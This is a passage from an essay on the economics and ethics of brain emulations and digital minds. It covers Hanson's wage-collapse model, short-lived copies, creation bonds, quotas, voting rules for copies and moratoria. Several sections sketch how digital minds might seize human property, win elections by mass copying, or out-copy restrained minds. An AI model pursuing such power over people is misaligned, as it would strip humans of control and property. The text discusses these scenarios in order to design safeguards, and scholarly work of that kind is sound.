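
Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labor, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. Labor includes both humans and any machines intelligent enough to replace them. Under competition, each worker earns the extra output that worker adds, αY / L. While intelligent machines are too expensive to build, L includes only humans, so wages rise with output per person. Once the machines are cheap enough, investors keep building them until a worker's wage equals the yearly cost of a computer that could do the same job. After that, wages fall as fast as computer prices.

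Hanson sets α at 0.25 and assumes computer prices halve every two years. With his other assumptions, output doubles every 16 years without intelligent machines and every 18 months with them. The table applies these rates to someone who starts with $50,000 a year in wages and $1,000 from capital, and reinvests enough to keep the same share of the world's capital.

| Year | World output | Number of workers | Wages | Income from capital |
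|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | $50,000 | $1,000 |
| 6 | 16 | 128 | $6,250 | $16,000 |
| 12 | 256 | 16,384 | $781 | $256,000 |

Workers as a group always receive a quarter of output in this model, so when output is 16 times as high and the wage is an eighth as high, there are 128 times as many workers. Someone who owns nothing is destitute within 12 years, while someone with a little capital goes through a lean period and then becomes rich. The digital workers never become richer, because their wages fall as fast as the price of their hardware and only cover its cost.

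This growth can't last long. If energy use grew as fast as the economy, it would reach the Sun's entire output after 44 doublings, or about 66 years at Hanson's 18 months per doubling. At the one-month doubling time he assumes in *The Age of Em*, it would take less than four years. Caplan objects in another review, for Econlib (2016), that zoning, natural resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks would hold growth back. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the economy's growth rate. Slower growth would give people more time to acquire capital, but it wouldn't by itself prevent wages from falling.

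### Why wages might hold up

Wages might not fall if some jobs remain exclusively human. Hanson suggests that people may pay for the status of being served by a real human. If such jobs keep the exponent on human labor at 0.05 instead of zero, human wages rise with output again, and the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18.

Jobs that machines can't yet do could have a similar effect. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, includes a model in which a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks is automated each year. Labor still ends up with about two-thirds of all income, because production depends on the few tasks that only people can do. But digital minds as capable as humans might be able to do those tasks too.

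Trammell and Korinek find that even if machines can do everything, wages may rise or fall depending on returns to scale, the importance of natural resources and the direction of technical change. To see why natural resources matter, suppose output is K^0.5 × L^0.5, where K is capital and L is the number of workers. If both grow 1,000-fold, output does too, and wages stay the same. Now suppose production also needs a fixed amount of land, N, so output is N^0.2 × K^0.4 × L^0.4. The same growth then raises output only 251-fold, and wages fall to a quarter of their old level.

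In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) notes that average wages have risen through two centuries of automation, but argues that human-level AI could break this pattern. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz also take the "Malthusian destiny" seriously, though they think taxes could compensate the losers under plausible conditions. Wages are therefore most likely to collapse if digital minds can do every job and some other resource, such as land or energy, is scarce.

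### What life at subsistence would be like

In passages that Econlib quotes, Hanson argues that low wages needn't make ems' lives miserable. He says poor ems need not suffer hunger, exhaustion, pain, sickness or grime. Most of their jobs would be at least modestly challenging, and they could have excellent entertainment and a comfortable, indefinite retirement. Since nearly all ems would be poor, they wouldn't feel the low status that comes with being poor in a rich society. Hanson adds that almost all humans lived on subsistence wages until a few hundred years ago, and that a billion still do. Caplan replies that hearing this would hardly make middle-class parents feel better about their child's poverty.

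Caplan also asks why employers wouldn't threaten ems with pain to make them work harder. Hanson thinks employers rarely use pain today because it isn't a useful motivator in advanced jobs. Caplan answers that they avoid it because free workers would quit, and that fear of execution was a powerful motivator even for Stalin's nuclear scientists. How well digital workers live may therefore depend on whether they can leave. A mind that runs on its employer's computer could leave only if it had enough savings to rent one elsewhere.

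A different defense is that uploads would choose to live this way. Hanson says that uploads who make many copies of themselves show that they prefer many poorer copies to a single richer one. But he also expects competition to favor minds that value life even when it is hard or short, and lenders to seek out people with extreme and pliable values. Such selection makes the uploads' agreement much weaker evidence that their lives are good.

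Suppose an em's life would have a welfare of −1, and 1,000 candidates each guess its value. Their guesses average −1, with a standard deviation of 2, so the most optimistic candidate will typically guess above 5. If employers copy only that person, every em will have agreed in advance to a life that is worse than nothing. Some might change their minds after living it, but employers would then copy the ones who didn't.

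Even if these lives are worth living, competition could create more of them than would maximize total welfare. In the earlier logarithmic model, total welfare on a fixed budget was highest with 368 minds. If copies are willing to exist at the neutral level, copying continues until there are 1,000 minds and their total welfare is zero. The total view would then support a limit on copying, unless the extra minds' work did enough good for others.

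### Deleting old minds to make room for new ones

Competition could also make lives very short, because running the newest version of a mind would earn more from the same hardware. Shulman and Bostrom note that a fully formed copy can replace a deleted mind immediately, whereas a human baby takes nine months to produce. Hanson told MIT IDE that most brain emulations would be "spurs", copies that last only a few hours before they end or retire.

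Suppose a computer runs minds for 80 years, and each year of experience adds 1 unit of welfare. Shulman and Bostrom say that death might be bad only because of the life it cuts short, or it might also be bad in itself. The table compares these possibilities, and its last column subtracts 0.5 units for each death.

| Lives on one computer | Total if death only cuts life short | Total if each death also costs 0.5 |
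|---|---|---|
| One of 80 years | 80 | 79.5 |
| 80 of one year | 80 | 40 |
| 29,220 of one day | 80 | −14,530 |

If death is bad only because it cuts life short, replacing one mind with another doesn't change total welfare, because the new mind lives the years that the old one loses. The average view favors one long life, since average lifetime welfare falls from 80 to 1 when 80 minds split the same time. On a person-affecting view, deleting a mind can deprive an existing individual of further life, and the replacement's good life doesn't make up for that.

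Spurs may be a special case, because the original survives with all its memories up to the moment of copying. Hanson suggests that some uploads would see the end of a copy as little worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much. That seems reasonable for a copy that lasted an afternoon, but less so for one that has spent ten years making its own friends and plans. The comparison doesn't apply at all when an operator deletes an obsolete mind and runs a different one.

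Operators could let old minds retire at a slower speed instead of deleting them. If cost is proportional to speed, the hardware for one worker could run 1,000 retirees at a thousandth of the worker's speed. But running a new spur every day would produce 3,650 retirees after ten years, and together they would need more than three times as much hardware as one worker. Unless hardware became much cheaper, operators would have a strong financial reason to delete retirees.

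### A test for limits on copying

Shulman and Bostrom suggest judging a limit on creating digital minds by asking whether we would accept it for humans who could reproduce as easily. They imagine that people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. If some people had enormous numbers of children they couldn't support, they would soon bankrupt any welfare system. Shulman and Bostrom think societies would probably restrict reproduction in response. If those restrictions would be acceptable, similar ones may be acceptable for digital minds.

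The test applies two principles from Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination says that a difference in material alone makes no difference to moral status. The Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination says the same about beings that differ only in how they came into existence. Treating digital minds as inferior because they run on silicon or because somebody built them would violate these principles. But a limit on creating minds that applies to anyone who can produce an adult copy in a minute doesn't have to imply that anyone is inferior.

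A neutrally worded law can still be unfair. A law that gave votes only to beings that need sleep wouldn't mention computers, but it could exclude every digital mind. It would fail the test, because humans who no longer needed sleep wouldn't accept losing their votes.

Governments have sometimes imposed cruel limits on human reproduction, so even if societies would limit the copying of digital minds, those limits might not be fair. The better argument for a limit is that unlimited copying would harm others, including new minds that nobody could afford to support.

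### Bonds for new minds

As one limit, Shulman and Bostrom suggest requiring anyone who wants to create a mind to first post a bond large enough to meet its needs. On the earlier estimates, a brain-sized mind costs roughly $5,000 a year in electricity and hardware. At 3% interest, supporting it for 80 years would take a bond of about $155,000 if the cost never changed, or about $20,000 if the cost fell in line with a 30% yearly improvement in performance per dollar.

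A bond posted by the creator could protect both the new mind and the public budget, but it would do little to protect human wages. If a copy supported itself, its creator would eventually get the money back, so people could keep making copies until wages fell close to the cost of running one.

If creators got the money back when they deleted a mind, they would have a reason to delete any mind that stopped earning. Letting the mind own the money would be safer.

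Few people today would accept requiring human parents to post a $155,000 bond, since it would prevent most poor people from having children. The requirement is easier to accept if one person could create thousands of dependents in an afternoon, so a fair rule might require a bond only from those who copy quickly. A digital mind could then raise one or two successors without posting a bond.

### Quotas and taxes

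A creation quota could keep wages up by limiting the number of workers. In the contract-law example, if a quota held the wage at $50,000, permission to make a copy that cost $5,000 a year would be worth up to $45,000 a year, and so would making one illegally. Hanson expects that without a world government or strong agreements between countries, some country would allow uploads. Even with a world government, people might use cryptography to hide copies.

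It would also be hard to decide what the quota should count. If it limited the number of minds, an operator could run each one faster or make it larger. A limit on computing power would be easier to enforce, but it would also restrict programs that have no welfare.

Hanson thinks politicians would do better to tax copies than to ban them, and to give the revenue to people who lose out. In our example, an annual tax of $20,000 per copy would stop copying once the wage fell to about $25,000, more than the $10,000 the human lawyer needs. Total wealth would still grow, though more slowly than without the tax.

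But Hanson admits that, if we count each copy separately, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich. A copy that earned $25,000 would keep only the $5,000 it needed to exist, while the other $20,000 went to humans who might already own valuable capital. It would be fairer to tax people who own land, energy or computers, since they gain most when labor becomes cheap.

### Votes for copies

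Copying also creates a problem for democracies. If every mind can reproduce freely and vote, whoever can afford the most copies can win an election. Shulman and Bostrom, citing Ryan Calo's work on robotics law, note that a digital majority could then take control of public payments and even the system of property rights.

They suggest that an original might have to share its voting power with its copies. If someone made 99 copies, the original and each copy would have a hundredth of a vote. This would remove the political reason for making copies. We would probably want a similar rule if humans could duplicate themselves the day before an election.

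The rule becomes harder to defend as copies live their own lives. Identical twins have a vote each, although they began as one embryo. After 20 years apart, two copies might disagree about politics as much as any two humans. Giving them less say because of how they came into existence would be strange, and would at least go against the spirit of the ontogeny principle.

In an economy like Hanson's, the rule could also leave most of the population with almost no influence. Suppose 8 billion humans share the world with 80 billion digital minds, all copied from 1,000 originals. The digital minds would make up 91% of the population but have only 1,000 votes, or one for every 80 million minds. The rule might also lead copies to want one another deleted, because each survivor's share of the vote would increase.

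As a compromise, copies could share a vote at first, and each could gain a full vote after enough years of independent life. Humans already have to wait until adulthood to vote. The delay would stop people from copying themselves to win the next election, but they could still create copies in time for later ones. To prevent a permanent takeover, a society would probably have to limit how many minds people could create as well as how soon those minds could vote.

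### A temporary ban

Governments could also ban new digital minds until they had settled these rules. Metzinger argues for a moratorium because of the risk of suffering, and Caviola and Saad's participants leaned toward a moratorium until 2040. The speed of copying is another reason to delay, because it may be too late to introduce bonds or decide who can vote once billions of minds exist.

Like some of those participants, Hanson worries that a delay would make the transition more sudden. If computer prices halved every two years, the same money would buy 32 times as much computing power after a ten-year ban. He adds that the first uploads might then run so fast and copy so cheaply that later ones could never catch up. A ban that also limited the growth of computing power would reduce this problem, but it would cost more and be harder to enforce.

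It also matters whether digital minds already exist. A ban on creating the first ones restricts only their would-be creators, whereas a later ban could prevent existing minds from having successors they want. We might accept a short ban on copying for humans too, but a permanent one would be much harder to justify.

### Designing minds that accept limits

Limits would be easier to enforce if digital minds agreed with them. Hanson expects ems to respect human property partly because seizing it would threaten the legal and financial system that ems also rely on. Caplan replies in Econlib that ems could live through millennia in one calendar year. He calculates that if each generation had only a 0.5% chance of taking everything from humans, the risk would be about 40% a year. That figure corresponds to about 100 generations a year with independent risks.

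Designing digital minds to support human privileges, as Shulman and Bostrom suggest, could reduce this risk. They compare such privileges to the protection of minorities that are expensive to support, such as elderly and disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family.

Parents also try to pass on their values, but usually through education and example, which a child can question. Engineering a child's inclinations before birth would bypass the child's own mind. Shulman and Bostrom cite Jürgen Habermas and Michael Sandel for this worry, and reply that a digital mind may have no default character for its designers to leave alone.

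This reply is less convincing for brain simulations. A scan of a human brain comes with that person's preferences, so leaving those preferences unchanged is an obvious default. Even when there is no default, not every choice is acceptable. Parents have to choose an upbringing for their child, but they can wrong the child by choosing one that serves only themselves.

The preferences designers give a mind therefore matter. A mind with little desire to copy itself loses almost nothing under a quota and can still want a long and interesting life, but one designed to welcome its own deletion might lose decades of good experience without objecting. Designers could defend a weak desire to copy as a way to help everyone live together, but making a mind welcome deletion mostly makes it easier to mistreat.

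Designing minds not to want copies would also work only if nearly every developer did it. Suppose a billion minds never copy themselves, but one mind starts a line of copies that doubles about every ten months, like the workforce in Hanson's model. If nobody stopped it, that line would outnumber the others in about 26 years.
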